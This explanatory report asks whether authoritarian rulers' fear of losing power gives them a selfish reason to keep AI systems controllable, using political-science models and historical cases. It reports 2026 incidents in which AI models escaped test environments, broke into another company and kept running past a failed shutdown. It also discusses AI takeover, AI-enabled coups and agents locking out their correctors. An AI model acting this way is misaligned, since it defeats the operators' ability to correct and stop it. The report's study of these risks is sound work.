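# Authoritarian governments' self-interest in keeping AI systems controllable

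## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

An authoritarian government is one that voters cannot remove in free elections, whether a party, one person, the army or a royal family leads it. Such governments stay in power because soldiers, police officers, officials and censors follow orders. As they hand more of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), they will also need AI systems to follow orders. Some researchers and business leaders see this as an opportunity, because the rulers of China, which drives AI development along with the United States, may have selfish reasons to keep AI under control.

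The claim is that authoritarian governments will invest in the controllability of AI systems out of self-interest, and that other countries can build safety agreements with them on that basis. Controllability means how reliably the people in charge of an AI system can direct, correct and stop it. Authoritarian rulers depend on obedience, the argument goes, so they have more to lose than most from a system that stops obeying. An AI system that was capable enough to help run a country, and that nobody could correct or switch off, could remove a ruler from power just as a coup could. Any ruler who wants to stay in office has reason to see this danger, even one who is unkind, distrusts foreigners and doesn't care about humanity at large.

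Three predictions follow, and a reader can check each against what governments do:

- They will pay for controllability. They will fund research on it, demand tests for it, and accept slower or weaker products to get it.
- They will keep humans in the loop of coercion. A human is in the loop when a system cannot act until a person approves, so an officer would still have to authorise the arrest or the shot.
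- They will slow automation. They will hold AI back from work in which its failure could cost them power, even where the delay costs them money or military strength.

Partnership with other countries is a further step. A government could do all three things at home and share nothing with anyone.

The question became practical in 2026. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks through software or machines with little supervision, began to finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had estimated that agents could reliably complete only coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. On 21 July OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had left their test environment during an evaluation and broken into another company (ABC News, *OpenAI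 says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). In September a second escape led OpenAI to pause training again (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). By November the matter had reached heads of government. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump spoke of joint guardrails for AI after meeting Xi Jinping.

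### Where the argument came from

The best-known version comes from Elon Musk, whose car company Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai. Musk visited China from 30 May to 1 June 2023. In a livestreamed conversation on 5 June, he said he had warned the country's senior leadership about digital superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He said he had told them that an overwhelmingly powerful one developed in China would be a risk to the government's own sovereignty. He thought they "took that concern to heart" (AFP, *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI*, 2023). Five weeks later he made a stronger claim to two members of the US Congress. Butts's *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* quotes him saying that the warning "resonated" because no government wants a superintelligence to unseat it, and that he thought Chinese leaders were acting on regulation.

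Max Tegmark turned the anecdote into a general argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Tegmark is a scientist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in the development of advanced AI. In November 2024 he told CNBC, in an interview available through Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act*, that nobody needs to talk Beijing out of building AGI. He argued that the Party wants to stay in control and nobody knows how to control AGI, so the Party has a reason to abstain "even if the U.S. didn't exist". He told Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, that China and the United States would each impose safety standards on their own companies for their own purposes, and that both would have a motive to press other countries to join only after that.

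Tegmark's version is much stronger than Musk's. Musk said that Chinese leaders would regulate and cooperate, while Tegmark said that they had an incentive not to build the technology at all. Fear of losing control is a reason not to build it only if the rulers share Tegmark's belief that control will fail. Rulers who think their engineers can keep control can have the same fear and still decide to build it.

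Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its own AI out of fear for Party rule, since similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected Beijing to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do inside China. The Party adopted the internet and spent heavily on mastering it, which counts against the prediction of slower automation and in favour of the prediction about paying for control. The comparison is limited, however, because the internet never had goals of its own.

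Rivalry with the United States is the other obvious difficulty, because the argument may hold only if China has no rival. *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, a South China Morning Post commentary that appears to predate Musk's trip, accepts that a superintelligence might escape the Party's control but concludes that Beijing must race for it anyway because others are racing.

### Did Musk's warning lead to regulation?

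All public information about the warning comes from Musk, or from Tegmark repeating him. The official notices of Musk's meetings do not confirm it. *Qin Gang Meets with Chief Executive Officer of Tesla Elon Musk* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers trade, electric cars and relations between the two countries, but not AI. Musk met the industry minister a day later, and Ma's (2023) state media report, *Minister of Industry and Information Technology meets with Elon Musk*, lists only new-energy and connected vehicles. When reporters asked the foreign ministry about Musk's remarks in July, its spokesman replied with general statements about human-centred AI and international exchange, according to the account TechCentral carried.

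None of this shows that Musk made the story up. Official notices are short and leave out most of what people say. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) also notes that Reuters reported a meeting, which neither side made public, with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the Party's sixth-ranking official. Ding may have been a more suitable audience than the ministers. But Musk had a motive to describe his hosts as reasonable, and he half admitted it when he conceded "some vested interests in China", as quoted by Edgerton, a Bloomberg reporter.

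The stronger suggestion is that the warning led to regulation, but hardly any of Tegmark's account fits the dates. He says that Musk met the officials in "early 2023" and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that writes most of the country's rules for AI services, published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, seven weeks before Musk landed. AFP's reporters guessed at the time that this draft was what his hosts had told him about. The final version came out on 13 July, six weeks after he left. China already had some rules in this field, and MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes the April draft as building on earlier ones for synthetic content.

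The text of the draft doesn't support the story either. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) translates all 21 articles. Providers must ensure that generated content reflects the "Socialist Core Values" and does not call for the subversion of state power. They must submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public, check the legality of their training data, and collect users' real identities. No article deals with a system that resists correction or acts outside its operators' command. The April draft also covered research and development, but the July rules exempted work that reaches no public user. That change would be odd if Chinese officials had spent the weeks in between worrying about a superintelligence in a laboratory.

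Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* records that on 6 June, five days after Musk's departure, the State Council, China's cabinet, released a legislative plan for the year that included a draft AI law. The timing could fit, but the plan also covered money laundering, online payments, commercial encryption and much else, and it is hard to believe that a foreign businessman got a new item into such a document in under a week. Caixin Global's *China puts drafting AI law on national legislative agenda* (2023) presents the entry as an effort to regulate AI-generated content while promoting innovation.

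According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), Beijing tightened its control over technology companies from 2020 to late 2022 and then loosened it until early 2025, so Musk's visit came during the loosening. Chinese concern about extreme AI risks did grow in those years, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) finds that it began among the country's own elite scientists and later spread to policy circles.

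So the anecdote is weak evidence that Chinese leaders heard the argument, and no evidence that they acted on it. The argument may still be sound, because a ruler can have an interest in keeping AI controllable whether or not Elon Musk explained it to him.

### Four things that "control of AI" can mean

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "control", which officials, journalists and researchers use for at least four things. A government can be very good at one kind of control while neglecting another.

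Controllability here means only that operators have command over the AI system itself. A controllable AI agent stops when its operators tell it to, and their corrections to it hold.

Chinese regulators have been most active in controlling what AI systems say, which is different from keeping the systems controllable. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasted California's new AI law, which requires companies to plan for the possibility that a system exceeds human control, with China's rules, which concentrate on information control and data protection. A model that recites the Party line flawlessly as a chatbot can still ignore an instruction to shut down when it works as an agent. The one real connection is that China already reviews public chatbots for forbidden content, in what MERICS calls a de facto licensing regime, and regulators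 could add tests for obedience to that review.

Officials who call for "controllable" AI may also mean AI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and China has responded by trying to build its own chip industry. A domestic supply protects a government against a foreign power that might cut off or tamper with its technology, but it does nothing to make the AI obedient, since people can lose control of a domestic system as easily as an imported one.

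Finally, there is the prevention of misuse by other people, such as fraudsters, hackers or dissidents. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, well before any rogue agent does. In a case of misuse, the system follows instructions, and the problem is the person giving them. Better controllability may even make misuse worse, because a more obedient system is more useful to the person misusing it.

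Treating a censorship rule, a chip subsidy or an anti-fraud campaign as proof that a government fears disobedient AI confuses these meanings. They are easy to confuse in Chinese official vocabulary because a single phrase often covers several of them.

### Loss of control, and whose control it is

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's command and nobody can readily regain control of them. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe form, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch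 dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a passive form, in which people lose control because they rely on AI for so many decisions, without any system resisting them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It differs from controllability, because operators may still be able to switch off a badly aligned system. But poor alignment is one of the main ways operators could lose control. An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, would leave less time to notice a loss of control and fix it.

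An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run or change it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have promoted such models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. However, nobody, including the Chinese government, can recall a model once copies have spread.

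All these definitions leave open who is supposed to be in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that writers on the subject seldom define control, and that they should ask who has it and at what level. One group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. For a ruler, who has control is the central question. A system that faithfully obeys the interior minister would pass an engineer's test of controllability, but the president may fear it for the same reason rulers have long feared guards strong enough to overthrow them.

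Authoritarian governments differ in who holds power. In China the ruling organisation is a party with tens of millions of members, in Saudi Arabia it is a royal family, and in Myanmar after the 2021 coup it was the army. In a personalist regime, a single leader holds the decisive power rather than a party or army, and many scholars place Vladimir Putin's Russia in this group. These kinds overlap, and China under Xi has moved some way towards personal rule. A party, a family and a lone leader may each want different people to be able to shut AI systems down. Most of the public evidence about AI concerns China, and a finding about the Chinese Communist Party applies to a monarchy or a military junta only where the rulers face similar dangers and have similar means of dealing with them.

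## Working out what a ruler loses if AI stops obeying

The people who overthrow authoritarian rulers usually work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik examined authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and identified the cause in 303 cases. Regime insiders (people from the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces) removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

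Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his count includes Brezhnev's replacement of Khrushchev in 1964. He leaves out natural deaths and exits through elections, votes of a ruling body or hereditary succession. The 68% is therefore a share of forced exits, not a ruler's yearly risk of falling. It applies less well to rulers whom Svolik calls established autocrats, who have become so powerful that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. Stalin, for example, died of a stroke, a foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi.

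An uprising may succeed only because insiders stop obeying. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. When protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* treats standing aside while someone else overthrows the ruler as a second kind of military disloyalty, alongside staging a coup. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler. If he is right, counting only coups understates how much rulers depend on obedience.

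### Guards who are strong enough to be dangerous

The weapons and organisation that let an army protect a ruler also let it remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali responded by keeping his army small and short of equipment, but a weak army may fail against a rebellion or a foreign enemy. Other rulers use presidential guards or militarised police to counterbalance the regular army. Coups succeed less often against these rulers, according to Erica De Bruin's research, presented in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*.

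The dilemma may be milder than it looks. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, built a model in which a ruler appoints a general and gives him resources. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, knowing that an outside threat is on its way and that after a successful coup he would have to face it himself. He rebels only if

(chance of defeating the threat) × (chance that the coup succeeds − b) > c

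Here b is what the general already gets from the existing order, on a scale from 0 (death or prison) to 1 (ruling the country), and c is what he loses by attempting a coup. A grave threat makes the left side small, so he stays loyal. A ruler who knows how large the threat is can always find a mix of privileges and limits that prevents a coup, although this sometimes leaves him with an army too weak for the threat.

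In this model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat may give the general a force strong enough to overthrow him, and one who underestimates it leaves the army unprepared.

Rulers also choose how able their subordinates are. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin proposed in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) that rulers give up competence to get loyalty. Gehlbach, who is developing a later theory of dictators and their deputies, credits them with the first model of this trade-off. A clever vizier is better at judging how strong the ruler's enemies are, so he knows better when betrayal would benefit him. The ruler therefore prefers someone duller, whom he can also pay less. He avoids complete fools, who would waste resources because they cannot recognise a weak enemy.

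McMahon and Slantchev disagree. In their model, a ruler pays for troops and equipment but not for competence, so the ruler does better to appoint the ablest general available and give him fewer resources. They test this on the careers of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran–Iraq War.

The disagreement carries over to AI. A ruler could buy a weaker system that his engineers find easier to supervise, which would support the prediction that rulers accept worse products if they are easier to control. Or he could buy a very capable system and restrict what it may do, for example by keeping it away from weapons and outside networks, which would look more like slow automation.

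### Putting AI in the subordinate's place

In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier, but that both were always in danger of being overthrown or turned into puppets by their own subordinates. An autocrat who gives AI too much power could become its puppet in the same way. Harari thinks this would be fairly easy in a centralised system, since the AI would have to manipulate only one paranoid person. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to his book of that name, quotes him calling dictators "the weakest spot in humanity’s anti-AI shield".

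His argument depends on who controls the ruler's information. Courtiers have taken power from rulers by isolating them and deciding what they heard. An AI system that reads the surveillance feeds, ranks the suspects and drafts the morning briefing would be in a similar position. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler is safe as long as he understands the threats as well as his general does. A ruler who learns about threats from the same AI that is supposed to suppress them has given up that protection.

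The paranoid ruler is a less convincing part of the story. In a talk transcribed in archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari says that an algorithmic takeover lacks only enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. But paranoid people are slow to trust. Such a ruler may be easy to frighten with invented plots, but he may also insist on checking every report. He might well prefer the machine if he suspects people more, for example after surviving two coup attempts by his own colonels.

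A second argument for expecting trouble is that rulers discipline officials with threats and rewards, which do not work on software. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) concludes that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Fear of jail restrains human officers, but no court can meaningfully try an AI agent, and no prison can hold it. It can also move or multiply at great speed. Its loyalty to the nation or the Party is at best simulated, so the appeals to honour and sacrifice that strong states use on people are useless too.

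In McMahon and Slantchev's inequality, an agent that fears no punishment has a cost c close to zero. A grave outside threat no longer guarantees its loyalty, because even a small expected gain from a coup outweighs that cost. The ruler can still keep the agent too weak to succeed, or he can raise b, which measures how well the existing order already serves the agent's goals. He can raise a general's b with money and privileges. For an AI, developers would have to raise b through training, which is the task of alignment.

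Veitch expects alignment to fail, but asserts this more than he shows it. He also gives punishment too much weight, since it is only one way to get obedience. Engineers can retrain a faulty model, restrict its access or delete it, and a ruler has no comparable way to correct a disobedient colonel. But those methods work only while the engineers control the system, so a ruler who can't deter an AI with punishment has more reason to keep it controllable.

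### Where machines differ from officers

A general in McMahon and Slantchev's model would always rather rule than serve, as long as a coup is easy enough and likely enough to succeed. An AI may not want to rule. If it doesn't, the palace coup is the wrong comparison, and a ruler has less to fear than Harari suggests.

An AI system can still be dangerous to a ruler without trying to take power. It might continue a task after its operators tell it to stop, or lock out the people trying to correct it because they are interfering with the task. A ruler would not want models like the OpenAI ones that escaped in July 2026 in his interior ministry, even if they had no political ambitions. A failure at the wrong moment, such as the second day of mass protests, could remove him from office as surely as a plot could.

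Engineers can run an AI system through thousands of simulated crises before anyone relies on it and can partly examine its internal workings, neither of which is possible with an officer. But a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently in a real crisis, and identical copies have identical flaws. Human plotters must recruit other units in secret, and McMahon and Slantchev note how hard it is to secure those units' cooperation or at least neutralise them. Copies of one model can all fail at once without any coordination. For the same reason, a ruler cannot balance one copy against another as he balances the presidential guard against the army. He would need systems with different origins, or human guards kept alongside the machines.

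An AI may obey orders that soldiers refuse, and this is the difference that most tempts a ruler. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which the security forces tie a government to the population. The government cannot antagonise these forces too much, because they could overthrow it or let others do so, and individual members can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both ties. *AI-enabled coups* argues that even dictators rely on other people today, but that advanced AI could make it feasible to replace those people with systems loyal to a single person. With such systems, a ruler in Ceaușescu's position would not need the army's consent.

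Automation also tends to save money. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. So a ruler has two reasons to automate coercion that are unrelated to AI safety, and fear of disobedient machines will slow him down only if it outweighs both.

A ruler who replaces people with AI also loses the people who could have checked it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI must trust it to do the seizing and cannot easily use humans to control it at the same time. A sitting ruler who dismisses his guards because they might betray him has the same problem, since he will have nobody to send against the AI if it stops obeying him.

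Svolik argues that the only effective deterrent against a dictator who wants more power is his allies' threat to replace him. An AI security force that answered only to the leader would remove that threat. Members of a politburo or a royal family therefore have their own selfish reason to require several people's involvement in any decision to use force, even if they think the AI is perfectly reliable. If a regime keeps humans in the loop, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether its members are worried about the AI or about each other.

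### A worked example with invented numbers

A small model with invented numbers makes it easier to see how these considerations combine. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by a co-author of the vizier paper, says that toy models give a rough idea of how things work but are often impractical for precise estimates. The model here is cruder than his.

Suppose a ruler who falls from power loses V = 100, in whatever units he values his position. Human enforcers have a 4% chance of betraying him each year, so his expected loss from relying on them is 4 a year. If he replaces them with AI, a 1% yearly risk of human betrayal remains, because engineers and officials still run the machines. He also takes on a yearly chance q that the AI disobeys badly enough to bring him down.

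Without any effort to control the AI, q is 5%. The ruler can buy control effort x, such as testing, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms, at a price of k = 1 per unit. Each unit cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion:

q = 5% × e^(−x)

One unit lowers q from 5% to about 1.8%, and a second lowers it to about 0.7%. The expected yearly cost of automation is the human risk, plus the AI risk, plus the control effort:

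1 + 100q + x

The ruler goes on buying control as long as a little more of it saves him more than it costs. At any point, extra effort reduces his expected loss at a rate of V × q per unit and costs k per unit. He stops where the two are equal, which gives

q = k/V

With these numbers he stops at q = 1%, and getting there takes x = ln 5, or about 1.6.

| Choice | Human betrayal | AI disobedience | Control effort | Total per year |
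|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human enforcers | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Automation without control effort | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Automation with the ruler's best effort | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

If control were unavailable, this ruler would keep his human enforcers, since 4 is less than 6. He automates because he can buy control, which puts the three predictions from the start of the report in tension. A ruler may pay for controllability so that he can replace humans with AI faster. Conversely, a ruler who keeps his soldiers and policemen may spend almost nothing on controllability, because he has not yet given AI any work in which disobedience would hurt him.

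The choice in this example is close, and modest changes reverse it. If control costs 1.3 per unit instead of 1, automation comes to slightly more than 4 and the ruler stays with humans. He also stays with humans if the uncontrolled risk is above about 7.4% a year, or if his human enforcers would betray him less than 3.6% of the time. Some regimes do have unusually loyal forces. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion last because their leaders share power with commanders who fought beside them, which eases the guardianship dilemma. Such a regime has less to gain from replacing soldiers with machines. The Chinese Communist Party also came to power through a civil war, but the commanders who fought in it left power long ago.

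The formula q = k/V does not include the starting risk of 5%, so a ruler who faces a more dangerous AI, and still chooses to automate, spends more on control but stops once the risk falls to the same 1%. Beyond that point, more safety would cost him more than it is worth to him.

How much a ruler has to lose does matter. Egorov and Sonin, in a later model, argue that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose, presumably because a hated ruler can expect worse treatment if he falls. Doubling V to 200 halves the AI risk he accepts, to 0.5%. It also doubles the cost of treacherous humans, to 8 a year, while the cost of well-controlled automation rises only to about 5.3. On these numbers, the rulers with the most to lose are the most careful with AI and also the most eager to use it.

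All of this assumes that the ruler knows the risk. If he believes that even an uncontrolled AI would bring him down less than 1% of the time, he spends nothing on control. Authoritarian rulers have trouble correcting such a mistake. Egorov and Sonin describe regimes in which better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop a disastrous decision, as with Mao's Great Leap Forward. An engineer who thinks that the new policing system is unsafe may prefer to keep quiet. So a ruler can have a real interest in controllability and still do very little about it if nobody dares to tell him how large the danger is.

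### What the ruler leaves out of his calculation

The most a ruler can lose is everything he has, which limits how much he will spend on safety. An AI that escaped his control could also harm his citizens and people abroad, but he has no selfish reason to count their losses. Elected governments and companies can also neglect other people's losses.

Suppose outsiders would lose 400 if the ruler's AI disobeyed, bringing the total loss to 500. Once the AI is in use, the best level of risk for everyone together is k/500, or 0.2%. Reaching it takes a control effort of about 3.2, twice what the ruler chooses for himself. At his preferred risk of 1%, outsiders bear an expected loss of 4 a year. He imposes this on them to save himself 0.4, the difference between automation and human enforcers.

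Outsiders might press him to meet the higher standard at his own expense. His yearly cost would then be 4.4, made up of 1 for human betrayal, 0.2 for AI disobedience and 3.2 for control, so he would go back to human enforcers. In this example that is the best outcome for outsiders because it leaves them with no AI risk. If they paid for the extra effort themselves, he would automate, and they would still face an expected loss of 0.8 a year on top of what they had paid.

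Helping the ruler control AI can increase the risk to outsiders. Suppose control costs him 1.3 per unit, so he still relies on humans, and foreign researchers then give him better methods that lower the cost to 1. He now automates, and the expected loss to outsiders rises from zero to 4 a year. Further cost reductions lower the risk, but the cost would have to fall to 0.2 before he chose to bring q down to 0.2%.

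This reverses if he was going to automate anyway, perhaps because AI surveillance is much cheaper than paying informers. Better methods of control then lower the risk to outsiders from the start. His own citizens could still be worse off, because the 400 covers only what happens when the AI disobeys. When it obeys, they lose the protection that Romanians had in 1989, when the army refused to keep using force against them.

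## Comparing rulers with elected governments and companies

Other countries can base an agreement on a ruler's fear of disobedient AI only if that fear makes him reasonably careful. The obvious way to judge this is to compare him with elected governments and companies that use the same technology. They differ from him in how much they would lose if it disobeyed, and in how well they can notice and stop a problem.

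### What each would lose

Dictators usually suffer far more from losing power than elected leaders do. A defeated prime minister can stand for election again. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz find that leaders of personalist regimes are especially likely to end up in exile, in prison or dead. Company executives risk much less. Boeing's chief executive Dennis Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019, after two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people, and left with about $62 million in stock and pension awards.

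In the worked example, a ruler who used AI reduced the yearly risk of disastrous disobedience until it equalled k/V, where k is the price of a unit of control effort and V is what he would lose. The same formula works for a company or an elected government if V is their loss. The table changes only V, keeping k at 1 and the uncontrolled risk at 5%. All the values are invented.

| Who runs the AI | Loss (V) | Yearly risk accepted | Control effort bought |
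|---|---|---|---|
| Secure ruler | 100 | 1% | 1.6 |
| Ruler with even odds of falling anyway | 50 | 2% | 0.9 |
| Company with limited liability | 20 | 5% | 0 |
| Government whose voters punish wider harm | 200 | 0.5% | 2.3 |

The insecure ruler may well lose power for some other reason, such as a war or an uprising. Half the time, the AI would only take what he was about to lose anyway, so his V is 50 and he accepts twice the risk. This assumes that the AI doesn't affect the other threats to his power. If he thinks that only a hastily built surveillance system can save him from the uprising, he might accept far more than 2%. But a smaller V also gives him less reason to automate. On the earlier figures for human betrayal, he would expect to lose 2 a year with human enforcers and about 2.4 with well-controlled AI, so he would keep the humans.

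The company's result comes from limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. With V at 20, the company would stop buying control once the risk was down to 5%, and the risk starts there, so it buys none. If legislators let a court make the company pay 180 of the 400 that outsiders would lose, the company's V would rise to 200, and it would be as careful as the government in the last row.

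Veitch doubts that the law can do this. He cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that large technology companies move across borders more easily than the agencies that police them, and that trade-secret laws shield the companies from public review. Many governments also buy surveillance and security software from these companies and don't want to reveal how it works.

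The elected government's V is 200 only because voters would vote out a government that let AI harm the public. Ministers can usually retire safely, so they personally have less to lose than a dictator. If voters blame the company instead, or if the harm appears after the next election, the government's V may be no higher than the company's. Voters also care most about harm at home, so an elected government may neglect harm to foreigners almost as much as a dictator does.

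On these assumptions, a secure ruler has more reason to be careful than a lightly regulated company, but less than a government with attentive voters. The order could easily be different with the real values.

### Knowing when to stop, and being able to

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. An authoritarian ruler is well placed to intervene. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted what would have been the largest share offering in history, by the financial technology company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. A government that can do that can also order a laboratory to stop training a model. An American president would usually need a law or the company's consent to do the same, and could expect a lawsuit.

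Rulers find it much harder to detect problems with AI systems, because a ruler's power to halt a company also makes people afraid to tell him when he should. Rulers know this, and many set up rival agencies to inform on one another. But these agencies also depend on the ruler's favour, and an engineer they ignore has no independent court or newspaper to turn to.

The Soviet Union's failure to act on known dangers and share information about them contributed to the disaster at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine. The reactors there had two dangerous flaws. At low power, the nuclear reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. The control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to slow the reaction, also had graphite sections that could briefly speed it up when the rods were lowered from their highest position. Engineers observed the second effect in 1983 at a reactor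 of the same type in Lithuania. The design organisation told other plants that it would restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but it never did. The authorities had also kept the details of a 1975 accident near Leningrad from staff at other plants.

On 26 April 1986, at the end of a badly run test, the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button. They did not know the button could make the reaction surge, and the reactor exploded. That August, Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the operators were mainly to blame. The operators had made serious mistakes, but in 1992 the agency's safety advisers revised their account and put much more weight on the reactor's design and on information the designers had failed to pass on.

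Soviet leaders had strong selfish reasons to want safe reactors. Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse, though he had an obvious motive to blame a reactor rather than his own policies. But the leaders who stood to lose their country did not know about the reactor's flaw. The disaster also shows how little they cared about harm abroad. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

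Democracies have similar failures, and the Boeing 737 MAX is one of the closest parallels. Boeing gave the aircraft software that could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight whose pilots did not know it existed, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing then told airlines about the software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated internally that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, less than five months after the first.

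So a free press and an elected legislature did not protect the passengers on either flight, but they did help bring out the truth afterwards. Reporters, congressional investigators and prosecutors uncovered internal messages and the FAA's estimate, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. The Soviet public did not get a comparable account of Chernobyl until their state was collapsing.

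China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash and two days before the FAA did. The decision was easier for China because the manufacturer was American, but it shows how fast an authoritarian government can act on a danger that everyone can see. Such a government has a much harder time acting on a flaw known only to a few frightened engineers. Two disasters can't show which system fails more often, but they suggest that a ruler's advantage in stopping things is most useful after a danger becomes public.

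### What American companies and Washington did in 2026

The company in the table spends nothing on control, while real AI companies spent a good deal in 2026. That summer, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This kind of training rewards a model for success at tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the monitoring rules that came with the announcement. Automated tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the run immediately.

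The system soon failed in practice. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring tools raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. That appears to be about two hours longer than the August rules allowed.

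OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company went further in October and ended internet access for its most advanced models during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It described full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, as something to work towards.

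These steps slowed OpenAI down in a fast-moving market, so its V is clearly higher than 20. Embarrassment, a Senate investigation and worried employees can all hurt a company long before a court makes it pay damages. But the September pause lasted only 11 days and followed a failure that OpenAI could hardly ignore. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted in August that both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the developer of Claude, were taking precautions but neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause.

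Outsiders had some chance to check Anthropic's confidence. In its August risk report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment.

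A company that relies on its models' limited abilities for safety will lose that protection as the models improve. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, even as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

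METR's independence is limited. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing from it. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the removal, which an inspector working for a dictator could not safely do.

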